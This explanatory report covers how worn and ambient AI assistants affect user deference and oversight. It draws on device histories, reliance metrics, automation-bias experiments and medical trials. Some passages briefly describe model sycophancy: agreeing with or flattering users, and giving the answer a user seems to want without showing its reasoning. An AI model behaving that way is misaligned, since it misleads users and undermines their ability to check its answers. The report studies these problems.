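# How always-present wearable and ambient AI changes user deference and oversight

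## What is always-present AI, and how is deference to it measured?

Always-present AI is an artificial intelligence assistant built into something a person wears or keeps in a room. It stays available through the day, so the user doesn't have to open it like an app. Most of these assistants use a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text that replies to text and, in newer models, to sound or images. Phone chatbots use the same kind of model, but an always-present assistant sits on a wrist, over the eyes, in an ear or on a kitchen shelf, where it can detect what its owner is doing and answer while they are still doing it.

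The closeness that makes these devices useful may also encourage *deference*, which means accepting what a system proposes in place of one's own judgment. Someone who hears an answer in their ear halfway through a conversation has little time to check it and may go along with it. It is hard to say whether always-present devices increase deference, partly because most of the relevant experiments put people in front of a screen.

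The devices come in several forms. A pendant or wristband is mostly a microphone. CBS News, in *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026), described a silicone band that transcribes a meeting and then suggests reminders and tasks. Glasses usually add a camera, so a traveller can look at a foreign menu and hear a translation or read it on the lens. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, define the category loosely, including frames with displays and frames that have only audio or only a camera. An earpiece can give a cyclist directions. A room speaker can tell a cook with wet hands how long to boil eggs, and everyone else in the kitchen hears it too. A robotic pet that responds to touch and speech might keep an older man company and remind him to take his tablets.

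An always-present device doesn't have to record all the time. Amazon, which owns the wristband's maker, Bee, says a button starts and stops recording. Other devices keep a microphone on to detect a wake word, a spoken phrase that starts the assistant, and some record for hours. *Ambient capture* is continuous or frequent recording of what happens around a device. A *bystander* is anyone the device records who does not use it.

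### From a remark at dinner to a reply in the ear

Suppose a dinner guest says that her mother's train gets in at 6:15 on Friday. The host quietly asks the AI in his glasses whether he can meet the train after work. The software has transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", so it tells him through the glasses' speakers that he can, since he finishes at six and the station is twenty minutes away. He will arrive five minutes after the train.

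The first step is sensing. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which a very low-power chip monitors for wake words and movement while the main processor sleeps. This saves power, which matters because most commercial glasses run on a battery with less than a twentieth of a typical phone's capacity. But the guest's remark reaches the system only if the glasses were already capturing audio when she spoke. A microphone can miss a word under the clatter of plates, or pick up speech from the television as if it were another guest's. The host sees at most a small light, which his guests may not see or understand. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports a security engineer's complaint that the Bee devices' light and consent prompt reach the wearer but not the people being recorded.

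Next, software turns the sound into text and any picture into a description. At this step, 6:15 became 6:50. The host can't see the transcript at the table. He may be able to read it later on his phone, but some devices keep no recording to check it against. Amazon, for example, states that Bee stores transcripts and summaries but never the audio. Discarding the audio protects privacy but removes the best evidence of a transcription error.

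The system then adds stored information. Yuan and colleagues say that glasses can keep preferences, past exchanges and records of daily life, and Amazon says Bee draws on months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health data. The stored information often includes a *memory profile*, a summary of facts about the user that goes to the model with each new request. In the host's case, the useful fact is that he finishes work at six. That fact could be out of date, or it could have come from a guest's remark that the software recorded as being about him. He can tell from the spoken reply that the system has some record of his working hours, but not where it came from or how old it is.

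All of this goes to the language model. The chips in current glasses cannot run the largest models, so the device does light processing itself and sends harder reasoning to remote servers, as Yuan and colleagues explain. The model can make errors even when every input is right. It may guess the travel time or give the answer the host seems to want, without showing him how it reached that answer.

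The last step is delivery, by voice or on a lens. Six of the twelve glasses that Yuan and colleagues compare have no display, so they can reply only by sound. A spoken reply has to be short, so it leaves out details. In this example, it left out the arrival time. If the voice had repeated "6:50", the host might well have noticed the mistake, since he had heard the guest too. Without it, he can catch the mistake only by doing the calculation he had just handed over.

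On some devices, the assistant can also take actions. Amazon says Bee can draft an email or create a calendar invitation from something the wearer mentioned in passing, and a wrong time would then reach other people.

### Four properties that arrive together

Wearable AI has at least four properties that could each change how people respond to advice. A device may have any combination of them, though people tend to talk about "wearable AI" as one thing.

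The first feature is delivery by voice or in the wearer's view, rather than as text on a screen that the user chose to look at. The second is that the assistant is available all day and may offer *proactive assistance*, meaning help that nobody asked for. The third is personal knowledge, drawn from the memory profile and the data behind it. The fourth is a companion-like character, which a designer can create with a warm voice, a name, a friendly manner or a pet-like body.

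The Bee wristband shows why it helps to consider these features separately. Its transcripts and summaries appear in a phone app, so in delivery it is close to an ordinary chatbot, but it scores high on the other features. Amazon advertises unrequested "Daily Insights" about the wearer's moods and relationships, drawn from weeks of data, and compares the result to "a coach who actually knows their life". If Bee's owners followed its suggestions uncritically, that alone wouldn't show whether the cause was the timing, the data or the coach-like manner. Other products combine the features differently, such as a plain kitchen speaker, which has a voice but hardly any of the other three, or a phone chatbot with a long memory, which has the personal knowledge but isn't worn on the body.

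Experimenters can vary the properties separately. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied two of them, warmth and the use of personal context, in a conversational assistant. In each version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving an expert's proposal to rejecting it after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust in the study, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted how much participants relied on it. This is a single study of an assistant that participants did not wear, and it did not test the effects of voice or constant availability.

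### What people believe and what they do

*Trust* is a person's belief that a system will perform well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust from *reliance*, the observable act of taking advice. Deference is reliance that displaces the person's own judgment.

*Verification* is any step a user takes to check an answer against another source before acting on it, such as asking the guest to repeat the time. *Oversight* is the broader ability of the user, or someone else, to notice, check, correct and stop what a system says or does. A host who never verifies anything may still have oversight if he can cancel the calendar invitation, but he has very little if the invitation goes out without his seeing it.

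*Automation bias* is people's tendency to favour automated advice over other information, even when the other information is correct. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree excessively with users, flatter them or mirror them. The two can compound each other, because a sycophantic assistant's agreement with a user's mistake looks like independent support for it.

Questionnaires can measure trust reasonably well, but they can't measure all of this. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust scales, describes a three-item scale that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts whether people *intend* to rely on it. The review also warns that a high or low score does not by itself show good judgment, and it recommends measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately.

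People's stated willingness to follow an AI's advice can differ widely from what they do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot and were told the correct answer after each conversation. For one group of 37, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. The students noticed, and when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average answer of 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Yet 61% of them had ended up agreeing with it in the fifth conversation.

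The 61% compares with about 40% that the researchers expected to switch by chance, because each student had felt unsure about the last question. The figure also includes acceptance of both good and bad advice, since the chatbot always took the side opposite to the student's and was right about half the time in that round.

Another experiment in the series measures deference more cleanly, because its last question was one the participant had already answered correctly and with confidence, so any agreement with the chatbot was a mistake. Among participants who had received feedback throughout, 21% gave in to a chatbot with a record of being wrong, compared with 67% for one with a record of being right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance, and participants did not rate either chatbot as more reliable than the other. The chats were typed and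 covered physics and probability puzzles, so they differ from everyday conversation. But the no-feedback version seems closer to daily life with a worn device, where people are rarely told whether an answer is correct.

Other studies also find that people's attitudes toward AI only loosely match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated moderately with following the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Low trust did seem to prompt some verification. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as error-prone and shallow but still relied on it heavily, which the study attributes to the social side of asking a machine instead of a human expert.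 Conversely, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a preference for AI advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices carried an incentive.

Self-report is a similarly weak measure of sycophancy. The same study measured *perceived* sycophancy with statements such as "The advice was aligned with my initial opinion." A person whose opinion was correct would agree with that statement after honest advice. To establish actual sycophancy, a researcher has to show that the model's answer changes with the user's views while the facts stay the same.

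### Counting the wrong answers that people accept

The behavioural alternative is to count. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and *underreliance* is the share of right advice that the person rejects:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers given

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong. User A accepts 70 right answers and 20 wrong ones. User B accepts 74 right and 5 wrong. User C accepts 59 right and 20 wrong, rejecting more answers than A without catching more errors.

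| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Acceptance | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 70 | 20 | 90% | 80% | 6.7% |
| User B | 74 | 5 | 79% | 20% | 1.3% |
| User C | 59 | 20 | 79% | 80% | 21.3% |

The acceptance rates of A and B differ by only 11 percentage points, but A accepts four times as many errors. Acceptance rate is even less useful for comparing B and C, because theirs are identical even though C does badly on both kinds of mistake.

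If every question has only two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one, B is right 94 times out of 100 and A is right 75 times (70 good answers accepted plus 5 bad ones rejected). A would have got the same score by accepting every answer.

This count doesn't distinguish wrong answers the assistant led someone to accept from those the person already believed. If B already believed three of the five wrong answers B accepted, the assistant changed B's mind only twice. To separate such cases, many experimenters record a person's answer before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on this design. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their answer, among those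 where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Some papers also compute "overreliance" using only decisions where the person and the AI initially disagreed, so two percentages under that name may not be comparable.

None of these figures shows whether users checked the answers. A user who accepts 70 right answers may have verified all of them or none, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they already agree with its conclusion. Conversation logs help only partly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users say next but not most of their private beliefs and later decisions. For example, if a host verifies the train time by asking his guest to repeat it, the assistant's log may not record the check.

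The counting method is also hard to apply to worn devices. It requires a known right answer, which exists for a train time but often doesn't for advice about a quarrel with a sister. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used crowd workers, typically in one-off sessions, so they provide little evidence about people who have worn a device for months. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. When an assistant speaks first, there is no earlier answer to record, so an experimenter has to estimate what wearers would have decided alone, for instance from a similar group who got no advice.

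## Which devices have people used, and how did they fare?

People bought more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, while the best-known AI pin and pendant sold only in the thousands. These figures are indirect evidence of how much users defer to the devices. People who return a device have decided it isn't good enough, but those who keep one for a year may rely on its answers or, in the case of glasses, may just like wearing them as sunglasses.

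| Device | Latest known price | Known sales | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin | $499, cut from $699 | About 10,000 by August 2024, with 3,000 returned | Shut down in February 2025 |
| Friend pendant | $249 | About 3,000 by October 2025, with 1,000 shipped | On sale with a new speaker |
| Bee Frontier wristband | $74.99 | Unclear | On sale since October 2026 |
| Limitless pendant | $99 | Unclear | Maker owned by Meta |
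| Meta's AI glasses | $379 to $799 in late 2025 | More than 7 million in 2025 | On sale, with growth slowing |
| Conversation capture on the Apple Watch | Part of the watch | Not separable from watch sales | In use by November 2026 |
| OpenAI's speaker | Unknown | None | Planned |

### The pin that buyers sent back

Humane, a start-up led by two former Apple employees, pitched the AI Pin as an alternative to the smartphone. It had no screen, but wearers could speak to it and read information projected onto their palm. Many reviewers found that it did not work, according to Fortune (2025), and the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee called it the worst product he had ever reviewed.

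Buyers seem to have agreed. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* gives figures from internal documents that The Verge had published: about 10,000 pins sold and 3,000 returned. Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year. Between May and August 2024, customers returned more pins than they bought, according to MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024). These numbers were leaked, and Digital Trends notes that Humane disputed The Verge's findings. But the company cut the price by $200 that October, which suggests that the pins weren't selling well.

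In February 2025 HP bought parts of Humane for $116 million, but not its AI Pin (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). Owners got ten days' notice. After 28 February their pins could only show the battery level, and Humane deleted any data they had not downloaded. According to The Decoder, only customers still within a 90-day return window could ask for a refund. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* argued that HP should refund the others too.

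About three in ten buyers had returned the pin by August 2024, which is evidence against the idea that wearing an assistant makes people uncritical of it. But they were reacting to its high price and obvious faults, and people can criticize a slow, unreliable device while still believing most of what it tells them. The shutdown also made it impossible to learn how the roughly 7,000 remaining owners would have treated its answers after a few years.

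### Friend, and the companion that OpenAI plans

The Friend pendant hangs on a cord around the neck and listens continuously. It's meant more for companionship than for doing tasks. The first version replied only by text, through an iPhone app, and often sent messages unprompted.

In *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about*, Roytburg (2025) describes wearing the device for two weeks. She often had to press her lips to the pendant and repeat herself, and replies usually took seven to ten seconds. It couldn't tell background chatter from speech addressed to it. Once, while a friend was describing a problem at work, it texted Roytburg to ask how she coped with "this manager and VP". After a partner broke up with her over the phone, she asked it for advice, but it had caught only fragments of the call. It later forgot her name, and after being told that her favourite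 colour was green, it described her as a yellow person. It did respond well at times. It remembered a man who had harassed her in a bar when she mentioned him again, and at a comedy show it remarked on the comic's rapport with the crowd.

By then Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants for a little under $400,000 and shipped 1,000 of them. It had spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026). Riders covered the posters with messages such as "AI is not your friend". The founder, Avi Schiffmann, told Roytburg that he had left white space on the posters so that people would deface them.

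The publicity may have drawn more people to Friend's website than to its pendant. Particle.news' *AI Pendant Startup Friend Pivots to Free Web Chatbot* reports roughly 1,000 activated pendants and Schiffmann's claim of 200,000 users for the free chatbot. There is no evidence of how many of those users came back, and trying a free website is a much smaller commitment than buying a $129 necklace. Still, the gap suggests that many people were curious about an AI companion but didn't want to wear one.

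Friend relaunched the pendant on 30 July 2026 with a speaker. The price rose to $249, and having the software remember conversations for more than 30 days costs another $10 a month. Each pendant has a randomly assigned voice and personality that the owner can't change. *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) describes videos of users that Schiffmann has posted. In one, a woman who calls her pendant "Vector" has a seizure, wakes in hospital and says she had hoped Vector was okay. Some owners are evidently attached to the device, though Schiffmann chose whom to show. The videos don't show whether such attachment makes people accept more advice, which is a question for experiments with companion-like assistants.

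OpenAI, the much larger company that makes ChatGPT, is working on a similar idea for the home, a portable speaker developed with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the project. The speaker would have a camera, a rechargeable battery and parts that move by themselves to make it seem alive. It would answer questions and messages, control appliances, and learn about its owner from their emails. It would therefore combine voice, constant availability, personal knowledge and a companion-like character. It had not been released as of October 2026, so there are no users to learn from yet.

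### Recorders that mostly stay quiet

Bee's wristband has had a better reception than the Humane pin, perhaps because it attempts less. It has no speaker or screen. The original cost $49.99 (Forristal, 2026, *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about*). GeekWire reported that the company added email and calendar actions and Daily Insights after Amazon bought Bee in 2025.

Amazon relaunched Bee on 15 October 2026. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, reports that the new band, the Frontier, went on sale that day, while the Eclipse, which attaches to the back of a phone, had no release date. The Frontier costs $74.99 and the Eclipse $99.99, but connections to other apps and to Alexa+, Amazon's home assistant, need a separate subscription, according to Levytam (2026) in *Amazon Unveils Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse AI Devices Starting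 at $74.99*. Bee has promised that people who bought the older band before the relaunch will keep their existing features for free. Rao gives a battery life of up to 21 days, while Friend rates its pendant at 15 hours, so a Bee owner has far fewer occasions to take the device off and leave it off.

It isn't clear how many people own a Bee. Siegler (2026), who bought one, describes in *Bee Here Now* being startled by how well the band worked. It identified his family members by name without his introducing them. When a hotel charged him for a drink that he said he hadn't ordered, he checked Bee's summary of his conversation with the bartender, and it matched his memory. He judged the summaries "Maybe not 100% accurate, but close enough for the purposes of aiding recall."

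Siegler relied on the summary as evidence, but he didn't clearly defer to it, because he had already made up his mind about the drink. A better test of deference would be a case where the summary conflicted with his view and he had to decide which to believe. He also found the device creepy, and couldn't say whether companies would rush to copy it or people would ban it. But his unease was about being surrounded by recorders, and it didn't stop him from using the summary.

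Limitless sold a $99 pendant for much the same purpose. It transcribed meetings, calls and conversations and turned them into searchable notes. Siegler thought Limitless was perhaps the most promising of the early wearables. Meta bought the company in December 2025, according to Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body*. The purchase is little evidence of how many customers wore the pendant or what they did with their notes.

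Demand is better evidenced for Plaud, which makes AI recorders. *Friend's No-Subscription Companion Strategy*, from the investor research firm Sacra, puts Plaud's revenue at about $250 million a year, roughly half of it from subscriptions. A subscription is better evidence of continued use than a single sale, although some people pay for months after they lose interest. *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, also found that some makers of AI devices were gaining ground faster with businesses than with consumers. That would fit Plaud's success, since meeting records are obviously useful at work. But an employee whose firm hands out recorders hasn't necessarily chosen to trust one.

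Apple has now brought conversation capture to a device that people buy for other reasons. Siegler wrote in October 2026 that an upcoming Apple Watch feature sounded very similar to Bee. By mid-November, Hindustan Times had published *Your Apple Watch Can Listen In on Conversations* (2026), a first-hand account of wearing a watch that can capture all of one's conversations. It is too early to know whether owners leave the feature on. Sales of the watch won't reveal this either, because people who only want a step counter buy the same hardware.

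### Why glasses sold, and what their wearers wanted

Glasses are the only form of wearable AI to reach a mass market. Meta doesn't report sales of its glasses, as Asianet Newsable explains, so the best figures come from EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that makes them under brands such as Ray-Ban. Two million pairs were sold between the launch of the current Ray-Ban line in late 2023 and February 2025, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year*. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than seven million AI glasses across all its brands in 2025, about 700 times the number of AI Pins that Humane had sold by August 2024.

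Scientific American offers a plausible reason for the difference, which is that people already want or need glasses. A pair with a flat battery still corrects its owner's sight or keeps the sun out, while a pin has no practical use without power. Price doesn't explain the difference, because Meta's glasses cost from $379 to $799 in late 2025, according to Particle.news, and the most expensive pair cost more than the pin ever did.

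EssilorLuxottica's *Q1 2026 Revenue* (2026) reported that the glasses supported the company's growth in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa early in 2026. By October their sales had slowed, according to trend.at's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026). Reuters reported in September that several British venues, including the large pub chain Wetherspoon, had restricted the glasses amid fears of covert recording. It isn't clear from the timing alone whether this backlash caused the slowdown.

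For *AI-powered smart glasses*, the telecoms company Ericsson interviewed 45 users aged 20 to 64 in the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Their glasses came from six brands. Most users were early adopters, more curious about new technology than the average person, and they used their glasses often. Ericsson has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells equipment for mobile networks, and its article ends by predicting that richer assistants will need networks with more capacity.

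The users liked having their hands free. They asked about the weather or an unfamiliar plant, followed cooking instructions and took videos of their children. They also made calls and listened to music and podcasts, which need no AI. One user called the glasses "a quiet, helpful sidekick", and another compared them to a second pair of eyes. Short battery life was the main reason people didn't use them for longer.

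The same users complained about the assistant's accuracy and its slowness with complicated requests. One person asked for a summary of the day's meeting, and the AI "messed up what I said". Yet users also hoped that future glasses would remember their preferences and past activities, and offer advice before being asked. One user who wanted a display expected to hand over more tasks if the glasses had one.

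These people had noticed errors and still wanted to delegate more, which does not necessarily make them gullible. Someone might want help with recipes and directions while refusing to let the glasses summarise another meeting, or might expect the next version to be more accurate. Ericsson asked people about their experiences and wishes but did not test whether they caught wrong answers. Because the interviews covered 45 keen users and had an interested sponsor, they are useful for learning what enthusiasts want but tell us little about other people.

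### Are wearers sceptical, or have the sceptics left?

The failures suggest that wearing a device isn't enough to make people trust it. Humane's customers returned their pins, Roytburg put her pendant in a bag in frustration, and glasses wearers complained about inaccurate answers.

This evidence has limits. The people who scrawled on Friend's posters were mostly reacting to an advertisement, and pubs that restrict camera glasses are protecting their customers' privacy, so neither group was judging an assistant's answers. Owners who gave up on their devices did so because of obvious faults: silence, long delays and replies that made no sense. A prompt, fluent reply that contains a wrong fact gives a wearer much less reason to object, so as devices improve, the old failures may become a worse guide to how people treat them.

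People choose whether to buy these devices and whether to keep them, which can distort measures of overreliance. Suppose 100 people buy a pendant. Half are trusting and accept 80% of its wrong answers, and half are sceptical and accept 20%. If everyone receives the same number of wrong answers, the group accepts 50% of them. Now suppose 30 of the sceptics return their pendants. The remaining 50 trusting owners and 20 sceptics accept about 63% of wrong answers, even though nobody has become less careful. A researcher who studied only the remaining owners might wrongly conclude that wearing the pendant had made people more deferential.

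The selection could work the other way if the most trusting buyers follow some bad advice, feel let down and return the device, while cautious owners keep it to play music. The sales figures don't show which happens. To find out, a researcher would need to measure people before they got a device and follow everyone afterwards, including those who gave up. Deciding at random who gets one would be better still.

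The wide gap in sales between glasses and pins doesn't measure how much people trust the assistants either. Someone who bought one of the seven million pairs of Meta's glasses can wear them every day for calls and photographs and never ask the assistant a question. Some owners who do ask have few ways to check the answers. Scientific American mentions that the glasses can read signs and menus aloud for people with impaired vision. A blind diner may rely on them completely because the alternative is asking a waiter, rather than out of carelessness.

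Sales records can't show overreliance because they don't track wrong answers. Return records don't help much either, since a customer may have believed every answer an AI pin gave and returned it because it was slow to respond.

Reviews describe only the mistakes that the reviewer noticed. Reviewers also look for faults as part of their job, and often test a device for only a couple of weeks. Roytburg could tell that the pendant was wrong about her favourite colour, and the glasses user could check the faulty summary against his or her own words, because both already knew the right answer. Someone who used the glasses to identify an unfamiliar plant might have accepted a wrong answer and thought the glasses worked well.

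## Why do people accept automated advice without checking it?

Someone who knows little about plants has little choice but to believe the glasses. But people also accept wrong advice when the correct information is in front of them. Psychologists measured this in simulated cockpits, where a pilot can compare a computer's warnings with the gauges beside it.

They distinguish two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid missed it too. A *commission error* happens when a person follows the aid even though other available information shows it is wrong. If a woman lets her wristband pick out her tasks from a meeting, and it leaves out a promise to phone a client, her failure to call is an omission error. The dinner host made something close to a commission error, because he had heard his guest say "6:15" and still went along with an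 answer that assumed 6:50.

### A simulator with perfect gauges

In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that displayed a message when it was time to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

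Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, compares students who worked with an automated aid to students who worked without one. Each student dealt with 100 events. On six of them the aid displayed nothing when the student needed to act, and on another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

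According to the 1999 paper's abstract, students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true for events where the aid failed, but the averages in the NASA report show a different result overall.

| | Events | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
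| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 isn't in the report, but it follows from the other averages.) With the aid, students gained about eleven correct answers and lost about six, so they did better overall.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Those who made the most errors of both kinds tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can think an aid is mediocre and still leave the job to it.

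Professional pilots also acted on a false warning in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The warning display showed a message reporting an engine fire, and nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Like the students who argued with an unreliable chatbot, they described a more cautious policy than they had followed.

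### Why people stop looking

A student who follows a wrong instruction may have seen the gauge and disbelieved it, or may never have looked. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges pointed to a failure in engine 2. They made 18 choices about which engine to turn off, and each time they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most followed the more reliable source, and on average they had no preference for the computer.

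This suggests that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from acting before looking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the written version also removed the joystick and the time pressure, and gave students reliability figures that cockpits don't display.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, offers a general explanation based on attention. A person with several things to do has to give some of them less attention, and a task that a machine seems to be handling is an obvious choice. Each time the person checks the machine and finds that it was right, the check seems like wasted effort, so they check less often. They then see fewer of the machine's mistakes, and it seems even more reliable.

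An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) illustrates both parts of the explanation. Volunteers in a flight simulation had to notice when an automated engine monitor failed, while also steering and managing fuel. They caught far fewer failures when the monitor's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when watching the monitor was their only task, they were very good at catching failures in either case.

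That result is discouraging for worn devices, whose main selling point is that people can use them while doing something else. A cyclist listening to directions has to watch the traffic, and a cook asking about boiling times has to watch a pan. Still, the volunteers were watching continuously for a fault, which is more tedious than judging one spoken answer, so the effect may not be the same size for worn devices.

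People can also be inattentive while looking at the right information. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes people who called up information that contradicted an aid but followed the aid anyway, apparently without taking in what they had read. A wearer who glances at a street sign while an earpiece says "turn left" could make the same mistake.

### Experience and warnings

Experts know better than novices what a correct reading looks like, but they have the same limits on their attention and may have seen the machine be right thousands of times. The 2010 review found complacency in both groups and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it.

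In a more recent experiment, expertise gave radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

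Experience roughly doubled the chance of resisting a bad suggestion, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a bad suggestion. These radiologists had no joystick task to do at the same time, so divided attention probably isn't the whole explanation. Seeing a suggested answer first may have changed what they noticed in the image. Real products might have less influence, since radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans.

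In another flight simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for half of the participants. This had no measurable effect, and neither did telling students in training that they *must* verify every instruction or giving them a co-pilot to help monitor the instruments. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they made just as many omission errors as everyone else.

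The attention account fits that last result. A wrong instruction gives a person something to doubt, and training can make that doubt more likely, but when an aid is silent, nothing prompts the person to check. To catch a task that the wristband left out, a person has to review the whole meeting, including the parts it handled well.

### Losing the ability to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can gradually take away people's ability to catch errors, even when they look for them. She was writing about industrial plants where engineers had automated most of the work and left a human operator to monitor the process and take over if something went wrong.

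Bainbridge starts with the engineers' view that people are unreliable, so machines should do as much as possible. The operator keeps only the tasks the engineers couldn't automate, including dealing with unusual failures, which takes more skill than normal running. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be out of practice when the plant most needs an expert. She saw a similar problem with checking. If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to judge whether any particular decision is right.

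Medical Economics reports a loss of proficiency among endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy, which may be an early example of people losing skills by relying on AI. The same doesn't necessarily happen with everything people ask an assistant. Someone whose glasses translate menus from a language they never spoke has no skill to lose, but someone who stops doing mental arithmetic or finding their own way around a city does, and after a few years might no longer notice an answer that would once have seemed odd.

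### Doctors and tutors with wrong answers from language models

Results from cockpit studies might not apply to language models. A pilot can check a warning against a gauge in a second, but a language model's answer may be a paragraph of plausible reasoning that the user has no instrument to check against.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

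The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six cases, but the researchers altered the advice in only three. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about twice the average loss. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

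The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that addresses this question. Incorrect AI advice pushed their accuracy well below its unaided level. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely.

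*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports the trial that most resembles the use of an always-present assistant. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while software transcribed the conversation and produced a changing list of possible diagnoses. The doctors could see the list in some consultations but not in others.

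In one study, doctors' first diagnosis matched an AI assistant's wrong leading suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. Hard cases mislead doctors and software in similar ways, so much of the apparent deference was a shared mistake. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance in a study this small. The doctors had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. This comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit somewhat, because the unaided doctors couldn't look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the software.

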